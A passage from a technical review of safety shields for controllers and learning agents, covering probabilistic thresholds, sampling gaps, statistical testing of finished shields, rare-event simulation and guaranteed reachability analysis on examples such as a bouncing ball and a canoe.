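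## Random disturbances: worst case or probability threshold

The simulations in the previous section missed transitions because none of them started in the right place. A simulation that starts in the right place can still miss a dangerous transition if it doesn't draw the random outcome that causes it. How much this matters depends on how the shield should treat unlikely outcomes. The safety game assumes the worst case, so it counts every possible outcome, however unlikely. Alternatively, an engineer can set a safety threshold, which is the largest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the shield may allow risks below it.

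### Disturbances with limits

The worst-case reading suits disturbances with bounded support, meaning that every possible outcome lies within known limits. For example, the ball always keeps between 85% and 97% of its speed when it bounces. If the controller can keep the ball bouncing even when it keeps only 85% every time, it doesn't matter how often such bounces occur. The guarantee therefore holds even if the assumed probabilities are wrong, as long as the limits are right. It also holds indefinitely, whereas even a one-in-a-million risk at every decision would eventually lead to failure.

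Brorholt and colleagues handled such disturbances in two ways in 2023. Simulating only the worst value, as they did for the ball, takes less computation than the other method. Their random walk also has a worst value, because the length and duration of each step vary within fixed limits. The player has to beat a deadline, so the worst step covers the least distance in the most time.

This shortcut requires a single value that is the most dangerous in every state, and not every model has one. In the oil pump model, consumption varies randomly around a known pattern, and the stored volume has to stay between a minimum and a maximum. The volume could fall below the minimum if consumption is high or exceed the maximum if it is low, so simulating only one extreme would leave one limit unchecked.

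The other way is to treat the random value as an extra dimension to sample. With n = 4, the ball would keep 0.85, 0.89, 0.93 or 0.97 of its speed at each bounce, and the number of simulations per cell and action would rise from 16 to 64. The number of cells would stay the same, because the factor is drawn anew at each bounce and isn't part of the ball's state. The random walk has two random values per step, so it would need 256 simulations instead of 16.

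Evenly spaced rebound factors include both limits of the range but leave gaps between neighbouring values. For a ball that lands at 9 m/s, neighbouring factors give rebound speeds 0.36 m/s apart, which is 18 cells on a grid with 0.02 m/s intervals.

### Noise without limits

Many common noise models have unbounded support. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), for example, gives every value a positive probability density. Suppose that gusts also move the canoe in every period, by a Gaussian distance with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A gust would have to move the canoe 500 standard deviations to blow it from the pond over the weir in one period. The probability of this has more than 54,000 zeros after the decimal point, but it isn't zero. In the exact game, every action in every cell can therefore lead to the weir, so round 1 removes all the cells and the shield allows no actions.

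Badings, Romao and colleagues note in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) that noise of this kind generally makes it impossible to guarantee that every run is safe, so they consider the probability of a safe run instead.

An engineer can also keep the worst-case game but cut off the tails of the gust distribution. If the engineer excludes gusts of more than 5 standard deviations, the largest remaining gust moves the canoe half a metre, and the canoe is safe up to 27.5 metres from the pond instead of 30. A larger gust occurs about once in 1.7 million periods, so the probability of at least one in 1,200 periods is below 0.07%.

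The worst-case game then bounds the risk without requiring estimates of transition probabilities. The bound is cautious because most of the ignored gusts would be harmless to a canoe near the pond. However, it depends on knowing how likely extreme gusts are, and measurements usually contain very few of them.

### What repeated draws leave out

Coshy's sampling has to work for any UPPAAL model, and Brorholt and colleagues found it difficult to detect random behaviour automatically. The tool therefore draws m random outcomes from each supporting point instead of using worst-case or evenly spaced values. This lets it accept noise with unbounded support, though the researchers warn that it may miss rare cases.

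If an outcome has probability p in each draw, N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of supporting points in a cell times m. The boost converter has two continuous dimensions, so n = 3 gives 3² = 9 supporting points per cell, and m = 20 gives 9 × 20 = 180 draws per cell and action. The table shows how likely the published settings are to miss an outcome in one cell.

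| Model | Draws | Outcome of 5% | Outcome of 1% | Outcome of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 9 | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| Boost converter | 180 | 0.01% | 16% | 84% |
| Random walk | 320 | under 0.0001% | 4% | 73% |

With the converter's settings, Coshy misses an outcome with a probability of 5% in about one in 10,000 cells, but it misses an outcome with a probability of 0.1% in most cells. The shield therefore largely ignores outcomes below a certain probability, although nobody has chosen this threshold. For the converter, the threshold is around 0.4%, where Coshy is as likely to miss an outcome as to record it. With m = 200, it would be around 0.04%.

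This cut-off applies to a single decision, so it isn't a safety threshold, which normally applies to a whole run. If every decision carried an unnoticed 0.1% risk of failure, a run of 1,200 decisions would have a 70% chance of failing.

The cut-off also varies by chance from cell to cell. Suppose a dangerous outcome has a probability of one in a million in each of the converter's 136,800 cells. Sampling would produce it in about 25 cells, and the shield might forbid the action there while allowing it in neighbouring cells with the same risk. The chance of detecting an outcome also depends on the starting points from which it can occur. If it has a probability of 5% from one of the nine supporting points and is impossible from the others, only 20 of the 180 draws can produce it, and the chance of missing it rises to 36%.

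With unbounded noise, no correct shield exists, because the exact game allows no action. Increasing the number of draws m brings the sampled game closer to that exact game. A shield for the canoe in Gaussian gusts would exist only because m was too small for the draws to include the extreme gusts.

A small number of draws can still be enough, as in the ball example. When the ball lands at 9 m/s, rebound factors between 0.85 and 0.97 spread its new velocity over about 54 intervals, and nine draws can reach at most nine of them. Yet Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run in 10,000 tests, so the outcomes that the draws miss must rarely matter in this example.

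A tight bound on the risk would require many more draws. If none of 180 draws is unsafe for a given cell and action, the risk averaged over the nine supporting points is below 1.7% with 95% confidence. For the bound to hold for all the converter's cells and both actions at once, it has to rise to 8.3%. Lowering this joint bound to 0.1% would take about 15,500 draws per cell and action. If the computing time grew in proportion, building the shield would take 34 hours instead of 24 minutes, and the bound would still cover only the supporting points.

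A common workaround for missing transitions is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Enough samples can then show, with high confidence, that none is missing. Gaussian noise violates this assumption, because cells further out in the tail have ever smaller probabilities.

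### Shields with an explicit threshold

A threshold is most useful when no controller can avoid all risk, or when avoiding it would rule out almost all useful behavior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced what later papers call a δ-shield, which blocks an action if it raises the probability of a safety violation by more than δ compared with the safest available action. The paper applies the shield to Pac-Man and to warehouse robots.

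Another version looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it for shields that they re-estimate during learning. In state s, the shield allows

{a : P(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ}

where P(s, a) is the probability of staying safe for h steps if the controller takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the best available.

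This rule is weak because the controller doesn't have to act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose every decision offers a safe route and a shortcut with a 1% risk of failure, and that θ is 1% and h is 10. The shield allows the shortcut at every decision because the controller could take the safe route from then on. A controller that always takes the shortcut fails with a probability of 9.6% within ten steps and 63% within a hundred. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk already taken and can reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

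*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a shield may need memory. An agent passes through three states, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. In each of the first two, the agent can choose an action that adds another 10% risk. Taking one of these risks gives a total of 19%, and taking both gives 27.1%. If the threshold is 20%, the shield should allow the second risk only if the agent avoided the first. A δ-shield uses only the current state, so it can't apply this rule.

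### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's risk within the threshold and never interfere with an agent whose risk is already within it. A classical shield does both when the threshold is zero. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can do both, even if it uses the full history of the run.

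In their example, the threshold is 50%. The agent moves to state A or state B with equal probability. In each, it can choose a harmless action or one that always leads to failure. An agent that would choose the fatal action in either A or B but not both has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable. An agent that would choose it in both always fails.

Suppose the agent is in A and chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have been harmless in B. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action in B to keep the total risk at 50%, which interferes with an agent that is harmless in A. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done in the state it didn't reach, which the shield can't determine from a single run.

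Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up part of one guarantee. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. Once a choice would take the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the example, the fatal action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either state, just within the limit, so the shield allows it in both. This shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it can fail to stop an agent that always fails.

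The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere, so it blocks the fatal action in both states. It guarantees that the risk stays within the threshold, but it is very restrictive. In the experiments, it allowed the same actions as a classical shield.

A saturated shield guarantees the threshold and can't allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in A and another only in B. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one by starting with only the safest actions and adding choices from an agent's logs, one at a time, as long as the worst-case risk stays within the threshold. The order of the logs matters because an early choice can use up the risk that a more useful later one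 would have needed.

The shields were tested in small simulated environments. The table gives results for agents that optimise their reward and disregard safety. Each entry under a shield shows the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Environment | Threshold | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | δ-shield | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
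| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 20%, 66% |

In these cases, the δ-shield acted either like a classical shield or like no shield. The corridor results are a good reason to use thresholds, since requiring zero risk blocked 98% of the agent's actions. The benefit was smaller for agents that acted at random. With such agents in the drone environment, the log-based shield allowed 72% of actions, the same as the classical one, probably because random behaviour rarely repeats the histories in the logs.

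Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the conflict by having the agent supply the missing information. Their method extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which requires known transition probabilities. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the threshold. With each action, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be lower than its unavoidable risk.

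In the example with A and B, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B, for an average of 0.5. It could then choose the fatal action in A but not in B. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that stays within its budget is safe and that, under certain assumptions, the best such policy earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because here the agent sets the budgets for both states before chance determines which one it reaches.

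### From finite models to grids

Heck and colleagues assume a finite model with known transition probabilities. A sampled grid doesn't provide these, however many samples are drawn, because the probabilities depend on where in the cell the system is. A canoe at 21 metres and one at 29 metres are in the same 10-metre cell, but if both drift, only the second is likely to end up beyond 30. A threshold shield for a grid therefore needs upper and lower bounds on each transition probability that hold for every state in the cell. A finite model with such bounds is called an interval Markov decision process.

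Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield can work with bounds of this kind, because it uses the probabilities within them that are worst for safety. In their tests on finite models, shields built from estimated probabilities without error bounds often exceeded the threshold when data were scarce. Shields built from bounds stayed within it, although with too few samples there was sometimes no shield. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which covers systems that can't observe their state exactly, also limits its guarantee to finite models. For a continuous system, it suggests adding a proven bound on the grid's error.

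Badings and colleagues obtained such bounds for linear systems with noise of unknown distribution. In their method, each action corresponds to a target point, and the controller chooses an input that would take the system exactly to that point if there were no noise. The system then lands at the target plus the noise, wherever in the cell it started, so the transition probabilities are the same for the whole cell. An action is available in a cell only if the controller can reach its target from every state there.

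The method draws samples of the noise and computes an interval for each transition probability that contains the true value with a chosen confidence. If the bounds are too wide to decide whether the threshold is achievable, it draws more samples. It has handled models with hundreds of millions of transitions. However, it produces a single controller, whereas a shield leaves several actions open for a learning agent. It also wouldn't work for the bouncing ball, because the player can only choose whether to hit the ball and can't steer it to a chosen height and speed.

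Later work extended the approach to nonlinear systems. The method in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) needs only recorded transitions and a Lipschitz constant, the factor by which the gap between two states can grow at most in one period under the same noise (1.2 for the canoe). Suppose the canoe paddles from 25 metres and a small gust leaves it at 24.1. Every other position in the 10-metre cell is within 5 metres of the starting point, so from any of them the same gust would have left the canoe within 6 metres (1.2 × 5) of 24.1, between 18.1 and 30.1.

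The method draws such a box around every recorded endpoint. The share of boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the share that touch the cell gives an upper bound. A statistical correction accounts for the limited number of samples. Unlike Coshy's draws, these bounds cover every state in the starting cell, including those between the sample points.

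The canoe's box touches three cells and lies inside none, so it doesn't raise any lower bound. Smaller cells wouldn't help, because the box is always at least 1.2 times as wide as a cell. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces this problem by also bounding the probability of landing somewhere in a group of cells. This suits safety, which depends on the total probability of all the unsafe cells.

Nazeri and colleagues also save memory by bounding each coordinate of the next state separately. With four dimensions and 20 intervals in each, this reduces the number of stored bounds per action from 51 billion to 26 million. In their experiments, which included a four-dimensional robot model, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that stores bounds for whole cells.

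The bouncing ball violates two of the method's assumptions. Bounces rule out a Lipschitz constant, just as they rule out narrow tubes around simulated runs. The method also requires independent noise in each coordinate, but a single random factor determines both the height and the velocity of the ball after a bounce. An engineer could try to bound the cases with and without a bounce separately, but would then need to locate the boundary between them, and simulation was meant to make that unnecessary.

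## What test runs show about a finished shield

Guaranteed bounds on every transition are hard to get for systems like the bouncing ball, so engineers test the finished shield as a whole. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues ran an agent under each shield a million times. For each shield with no unsafe runs, they computed a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a run is safe.

### The bound after a test without failures

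Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. All N runs are then safe with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were large, a test without failures would be very unlikely, so such a test is evidence against large values of p. The Clopper-Pearson method, which is the standard exact one, divides the permitted 1% error equally between the two ends of the interval. It therefore rejects every p that would give a clean test less than 0.5% of the time. The largest value it doesn't reject is

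p = 1 − 0.005^(1/N) ≈ 5.3/N

where 5.3 is −ln 0.005. The lower end of the interval is zero, however many runs there are.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on p | One failure in at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00053 | 1,900 runs |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000053 | 189,000 runs |
| 5.3 billion | 0.000000001 | 1 billion runs |

Tightening the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. Coshy simulated about 59,000 decision periods a second when it built its shield for the ball. At that speed, one computer would take under six hours to simulate a million runs of 1,200 periods, but 3.4 years to simulate 5.3 billion.

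The factor 5.3 comes from splitting the 1% error probability equally between the two ends of the confidence interval. A tester who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 1% at that end, which gives 4.6/N. At 95% confidence, the one-sided bound is 3/N, known as the rule of three. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* uses this rule to conclude from 30 successes in a row that the probability of success is at least 90%.

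"99% confidence" means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 99% of their intervals would contain the true probability. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that this shield's true probability is below the bound. That chance also depends on how plausible a good shield was before the test.

If one run in a million failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would rise only from 5.3 to 7.4 in a million. But the lower bound would rise above zero, and the failed run would prove that the shield allows at least one unsafe sequence of actions.

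### Methods that give the wrong interval

When a test has no failures, the textbook confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, is useless. It estimates the spread from the observed results, which have none, so it runs from zero to zero. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level. In their example, a rare outcome dominates an average, and the normal interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time instead of 95%. This is probably because an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 61% of such batches. An interval for a shield's average penalty could miss the true value for the same reason.

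Hoeffding's inequality, another common choice, is sound, but it needs about 94 billion failure-free runs to reach the bound that Clopper-Pearson gives after a million.

UPPAAL uses Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals, which are sound if the user fixes the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, UPPAAL keeps simulating until the interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this method isn't sound, because the tool is more likely to stop when the results happen to be extreme. According to UPPAAL, it can stop after 72 runs with the default settings when the probability is close to zero. A shield that fails once in 100 runs would get through 72 runs without a failure almost half the time. The shield papers avoid this problem by fixing the number of runs.

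### Two misprints in the published figures

Most of the published intervals match the formula, but two don't. In the preprint of the 2023 paper, the table for the bouncing ball gives a lower limit of 99.9999% for the probability of a safe run. For a million runs, the formula gives 99.9995%, which the paper also reports for the cruise control, the converter and the oil pump. The bouncing ball figure is probably a mistake. A limit of 99.9999% would require 5.3 million runs without a failure, so the printed figure understates the largest plausible failure rate by a factor of five.

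The preprint of the Coshy paper has an error in the other direction. A caption describes the shields as at least 99.47% safe after 10,000 runs, but the formula gives 99.947%. In the same paper, Brorholt and colleagues report an interval of 0 to 0.00053 for the ball's failure probability, also from 10,000 runs, which agrees with the formula. The caption seems to be missing a 9. Its figure would be correct for 1,000 runs.

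### Same model, same start, same length

The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. Most obviously, it does not cover behavior that the simulator leaves out. In a million simulated runs, the ball bounces tens of millions of times and keeps at least 85% of its speed each time, because the model never draws a lower value. If a real ball sometimes kept only 80%, more runs of the same simulator would not show what happens then.

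The bound also depends on where the runs start. Each test run of the ball starts at rest from a random height between 7 and 10 metres, and the bound applies to the average risk over those heights. It would still hold if failure were certain from a band of heights 0.016 millimetres wide, though that is hardly a practical worry. The bound doesn't cover a ball that starts at 5 metres, or one that the shield takes over in mid-flight. The test runs pass through many such states without measuring the risk from any of them. To support a claim about the whole shield, a tester could start runs from random states in all the safe cells.

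Then there is the length of the run, 120 seconds for the ball. An hour contains 30 such stretches. If each has a failure probability of at most p, given that the ball has survived so far, then

probability of failure in an hour ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^30 ≈ 30p

A million clean runs put an upper bound of 0.016% on the chance of failure per hour, or about 1 in 6,300, and 10,000 clean runs put it at 1.6%. Over a year of continuous play, even a million clean runs can't rule out a 75% chance of failure.

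This conversion assumes that later stretches are no more dangerous than the first. The test doesn't establish that, because the second stretch starts wherever the first left the ball, not from rest at 7 to 10 metres. Some failures also take many periods. In the canoe game with the missing transition, the shield lets the canoe drift to 30.01 metres, where paddling can no longer save it. The canoe slips back by only 2 millimetres per period at first, and goes over the weir after 42 periods. A test with runs of 40 periods would count this run as safe.

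Longer runs would reveal the failure, as would a stricter test that also counts a run as failed when it leaves the safe cells, which happens here after 38 periods. The stricter test needs almost no extra computation, since the program already looks up the current cell at every decision.

### The agent that chooses the actions

The bound also depends on the agent that acts under the shield. The random agent that Brorholt and colleagues used in 2023 tests a shield harder than a cautious trained agent would, because it tries everything the shield allows, including actions that no sensible controller would choose.

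A random agent rarely makes the same choice many times in a row. Suppose a shield for the ball has a flaw that leads to failure only if the agent chooses not to hit at 20 particular decisions in a row, and the shield permits all 20 choices. A random agent does this about once in a million runs, so a test of a million runs has a 39% chance of missing the flaw. An agent trained to save hits might do it in every run.

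This could matter for the bouncing ball. A random agent tries to hit at about half of the 1,200 decisions in a run, and most hits that connect add speed, which moves the ball away from danger. The strategy that Brorholt and colleagues trained under the Coshy shield hits only about 35 times. It benefits from waiting until the shield forces a hit, so it probably spends much more time at the edge of the safe region, where a missing transition is most likely to cause a failure.

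A random agent's test results also limit how often other agents can fail, provided that failure depends on only a few choices. With two actions, a random agent makes any particular series of ten choices once in 1,024 attempts on average. If failure depends on only ten choices, no agent can fail more than 1,024 times as often as the random one, so a million random runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.54% on the worst agent's failure probability. With 20 choices the factor is over a million, and the same runs no longer give a useful bound.

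The Coshy paper's interval of 0 to 0.00053 comes from testing the trained strategy. That is the right agent to test if the engineer will use it, but the bound applies only to that strategy. Retraining, even under the same shield, gives a different strategy that needs its own test.

Another option is to test the shield with many different agents. According to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), many statistical model checkers choose at random whenever a model leaves a choice open. The paper's method instead represents each strategy by a 32-bit number. In each state, the program feeds this number and the state into a hash function, whose output determines the action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program can try thousands of strategies without storing any of them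 as a table. For a shield, the program could hash the number with the current cell to choose among the actions the shield allows there.

This finds strategies that a random agent would almost never follow for a whole run, but it still picks them at random. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that the best strategy may always be among those not sampled, and the same is true of the most dangerous one. Spreading the runs over many strategies also weakens the result for each. If an engineer divides a million runs among 1,000 strategies and wants all the bounds to hold at once with 99% confidence, each strategy's bound is 1.2%. With all the runs on one strategy, the bound would be 0.00053%.

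A more direct approach would be to train an agent to break the shield by rewarding it for getting close to unsafe states. If the agent succeeds, the engineer has found a flaw, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence about the shield because a different agent might still break it.

### Retuning until the failures stop

Engineers usually test more than one shield. When a test finds a failure, they add sample points or shrink the cells and test again, as the coarsest setting for the ball example would require. The shield they keep may therefore have passed by luck.

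A shield whose failure probability is exactly 5.3/N has a 0.5% chance of passing. If an engineer tests 20 such shields, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This raises the bound from 5.3/N to 8.3/N for 20 tests, and to 7.4/N for the eight settings that Brorholt and colleagues tried on the ball. These increases are small, but the correction works only if the engineer counts every attempt, including unpublished ones.

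Reusing the same random numbers makes the result far more misleading. Suppose a shield has 1,000 missing transitions, each of which causes a failure once in ten million runs. Together they cause a failure about once in 10,000 runs. A test of a million runs would expose about 95 of them. The engineer adds those 95 to the game, solves it again and repeats the test with the same random numbers. If the repairs leave the other runs unchanged, the repeated test has no failures, and the formula bounds the failure rate at 5.3 in a million. But about 905 transitions are still missing, so the true failure rate is about 90 in a million, 17 times the bound.

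With new random numbers, the second test would produce about 90 failures and the mistake would be obvious. The safest procedure is to tune the shield as much as necessary, freeze it, then run one final test with new random numbers and report the result whatever it is. That result needs no correction for the earlier attempts.

### Making rare failures common

Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields by plain simulation. Larsen, Legay and colleagues explain in *Importance Splitting in Uppaal* (2022) that this mostly exercises a model's likely behaviour and can't reliably estimate the probability of rare events. Two techniques reduce the number of runs needed.

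Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures happen more often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Take the shield that fails when the agent declines to hit 20 times in succession, and suppose the tester knows which 20 decisions matter. At those decisions, the tester makes the agent decline with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The calculation is then:

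- The biased agent produces the failure with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.
- Each failure was (0.5/0.9)^20 times as likely under the original agent, so it counts as 0.0000078 of a failure.
- In 1,000 runs there are about 122 failures. The estimate is 122 × 0.0000078 / 1,000, or about 0.00000095, which is the correct value of one in 2^20.

The typical error is about 8.5%. Plain simulation would need roughly 145 million runs to be as accurate.

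The wrong bias can hide a flaw. If the flaw required 20 hits in a row instead, the biased agent would almost never trigger it, and the test would find no failures where an unbiased test might have found one. The formula for clean tests would not account for this, because it is valid only when all runs count equally.

Zuliani, Baier and Clarke (2012), in *Rare-Event Verification for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, describe the choice of bias as the main difficulty of importance sampling. They use the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the bias step by step towards the probabilities that best explain the rare runs found so far, and apply it to stochastic hybrid systems modelled in the widely used engineering tools Simulink and Stateflow. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process* (2024) adds knowledge of how a system fails, taken from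 a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of component failures that bring the system down. The paper includes a realistic case from the nuclear industry.

*Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) starts with an exact analysis of UPPAAL's timed models to find the states from which the rare event can no longer happen, so that the simulation doesn't waste runs on them. This is harder to do for a sampled shield, because the list of harmless states comes from the game, and the test is supposed to check that list.

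Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies runs that get closer to the rare event. In *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards describe it as estimating a series of conditional probabilities whose product is the probability of the rare event. For the ball, the tester could define levels by the height of the next peak, with each level closer to the point where no hit can save the ball.

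Suppose a run must complete six steps to reach a dead ball, and has a 10% chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before. The tester starts 1,000 runs and stores the state of each of the roughly 100 that complete the first step. The next 1,000 runs start from those stored states, and so on for six rounds. The estimate is the product of the six success rates observed, about 0.1^6, or one in a million. This takes 6,000 partial runs and has a typical error of about a quarter of the true value. Plain simulation would need over 18 million full runs to be as accurate.

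Copies of a run are useful only if they can develop differently. The ball's bounces and a random agent provide enough randomness for this, but with a fixed strategy in a deterministic model, every copy would repeat the original. The levels also have to suit the model. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2019) note in *Automated compositional importance splitting* that the method's success depends on the levels and that this keeps non-experts from using it, so they automate the choice. Distance to the unsafe region can also be a poor measure of progress towards it. The oil pump has to stay off for two seconds after it is switched off, so the same volume of oil can be harmless or critical depending on when the pump last switched. Dengler, Budde and colleagues, in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, address such cases by searching backwards from the target states and including timing in the measure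 of progress.

Splitting should work well for a shield that fails gradually, like the one that lets the canoe slip back a little further in each period. It helps much less if a single jump from a thin strip of a cell takes the system from apparent safety to a state it can't recover from, because there are no intermediate levels at which to copy the run.

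## Sampling compared with guaranteed reachability analysis

Test runs can only bound how often a shield fails. To rule failures out, an engineer has to ensure that the game contains every real transition, as the safety theorem requires. Set-based reachability analysis does this by computing, for each cell and action, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The game then gets a transition to every cell that the set touches. This overapproximates the system's behavior, so the shield is safe for the model but may forbid some safe actions.

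The reachable set can also cover the whole decision period, not just its end. The analysis can then detect a tank that overflows and drains again between two decisions, which simulations that record only their endpoints would miss.

### Moving a whole cell at once

A reachability tool treats the cell as one geometric shape and moves it forward in small time steps. A common choice is the zonotope, a symmetric polygon (or its equivalent in more dimensions) that a computer stores as a centre and a list of line segments. If the motion is linear, a matrix multiplication moves the whole shape at once. The tool then enlarges the shape to cover the curved paths between time steps. Shorter steps need less enlargement, but more steps are needed. In one case study, *JuliaReach* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019) follows a small system for 4 time units in steps of 0.001, which takes 4,000 sets.

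Jumps are harder. The condition that triggers a jump is called a guard, which for the bouncing ball is reaching height zero. Balls from the bottom of a cell land before balls from the top, so the set crosses the guard gradually. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the tool moves the set until all of it has crossed, then continues from the part that met the guard. The paper calls this one of the main challenges of the field, and notes that the sets from many consecutive steps often touch the guard. Following each set separately multiplies the work, but merging them into one shape adds states that no real ball can reach.

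The time step also limits how precisely the tool can locate a landing. If a ball rebounds at 9 m/s and the tool locates the landing only to within a step of 0.002 seconds, the ball's height at the end of the period is uncertain by 1.8 centimetres and its velocity by 0.02 m/s. On a grid with γ = 0.01, each of these is about two cells.

### 19 minutes against 41 hours

Brorholt and colleagues used the JuliaReach toolbox to build a guaranteed shield for the ball and compared it with the shields they had built by sampling.

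| Method | γ | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No failure in a million runs |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 4 | 19 min | No failure in a million runs |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 16 | 57 min | No failure in a million runs |
| JuliaReach | 0.02 | not given | not given | No safe strategy proved |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start state judged unsafe |
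| JuliaReach | 0.01 | step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

On the same grid, the guaranteed method took 130 times as long as sampling with n = 4. With 3.6 million cells and two actions, JuliaReach had to enclose 7.2 million sets of successors, each in 100 time steps. This took about 20 milliseconds per cell and action, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for 16 simulations. An engineer who is satisfied with a clean test could also use the coarser grid, where sampling was 1,100 times as fast as the only guaranteed run that succeeded.

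Poor use of the tool is an unlikely explanation, because Christian Schilling is an author of both papers. The ball is also well suited to JuliaReach in one respect, because its motion between jumps is linear and reachability analysis is relatively efficient for linear systems. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the amount of computation to the jumps and the large number of cells.

The failure at γ = 0.02 is harder to interpret. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that JuliaReach may have added false transitions that ruled out every strategy. But the exact game on that grid might also have no safe strategy. In that case, the sampled shields at γ = 0.02 would exist only because sampling missed some transitions, as happened with the converter. The experiment can't settle this, because a guaranteed method can fail to find a shield even when one exists.

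The comparison is more informative at γ = 0.01. JuliaReach's game contains every real transition and possibly some false ones, while the sampled game contains only real transitions but may miss some. The exact shield for that grid therefore allows every action that JuliaReach's shield allows, and the sampled shield allows every action that the exact shield allows. Where JuliaReach's shield and the sampled shield agree, both must match the exact shield. Brorholt and colleagues found that the two largely agree, with JuliaReach's slightly more cautious, so any mistakes in the sampled shield are confined to the small area where they differ.

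This is the best evidence that sampling can come close to the exact answer, but it comes from one model with two variables. It is weak evidence about systems with more variables or stronger nonlinearity, where sampling might miss more and JuliaReach would probably take much longer. It also doesn't show that guaranteed methods are always slow. The cruise control, for example, has no jumps within a period, and a formula gives the exact distance between the cars. Brorholt and colleagues kept simulation when they built their method into UPPAAL as Coshy two years later. The game itself works with either kind of transition, as they note in their 2024 paper.

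### Euler's method with an error radius

For motion without jumps, Euler's method offers a simpler way to enclose the successors. It simulates a differential equation by assuming that the rate of change at the start of a step lasts for the whole step. *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method* (Le Coënt, De Vuyst and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound on the resulting error. The computer stores a point and a radius, and updates both so that every path starting within the radius of the point stays within it.

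How fast the radius grows depends partly on the one-sided Lipschitz constant. If f(x) is the rate of change in state x, this is the smallest number λ for which

(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ λ |x − y|²

holds for all states x and y. The gap between two paths then grows by a factor of at most e^(λt) in time t. For a ball in free flight, λ is 0.5, so the gap grows by at most 5.1% in 0.1 seconds. λ can also be negative. If a tank drains at a rate proportional to its level, a fuller tank drains faster, so two different levels approach each other and the uncertainty shrinks.

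Larsen, Le Coënt and two co-authors used this method in UPPAAL Tiga by converting the point and radius into integer bounds, rounded outwards. For the cruise control, the guaranteed strategy was only slightly more cautious than the original.

Precision depends on how many Euler steps the program takes per period. With a relative acceleration of 4 m/s² and k steps, the computed distance between the cars is off by 2/k metres in each one-second period, which is 40 centimetres for five steps. Goorden and colleagues needed about 60 steps, which gives an error of about 3 centimetres, to come close to the bounds from their exact formula.

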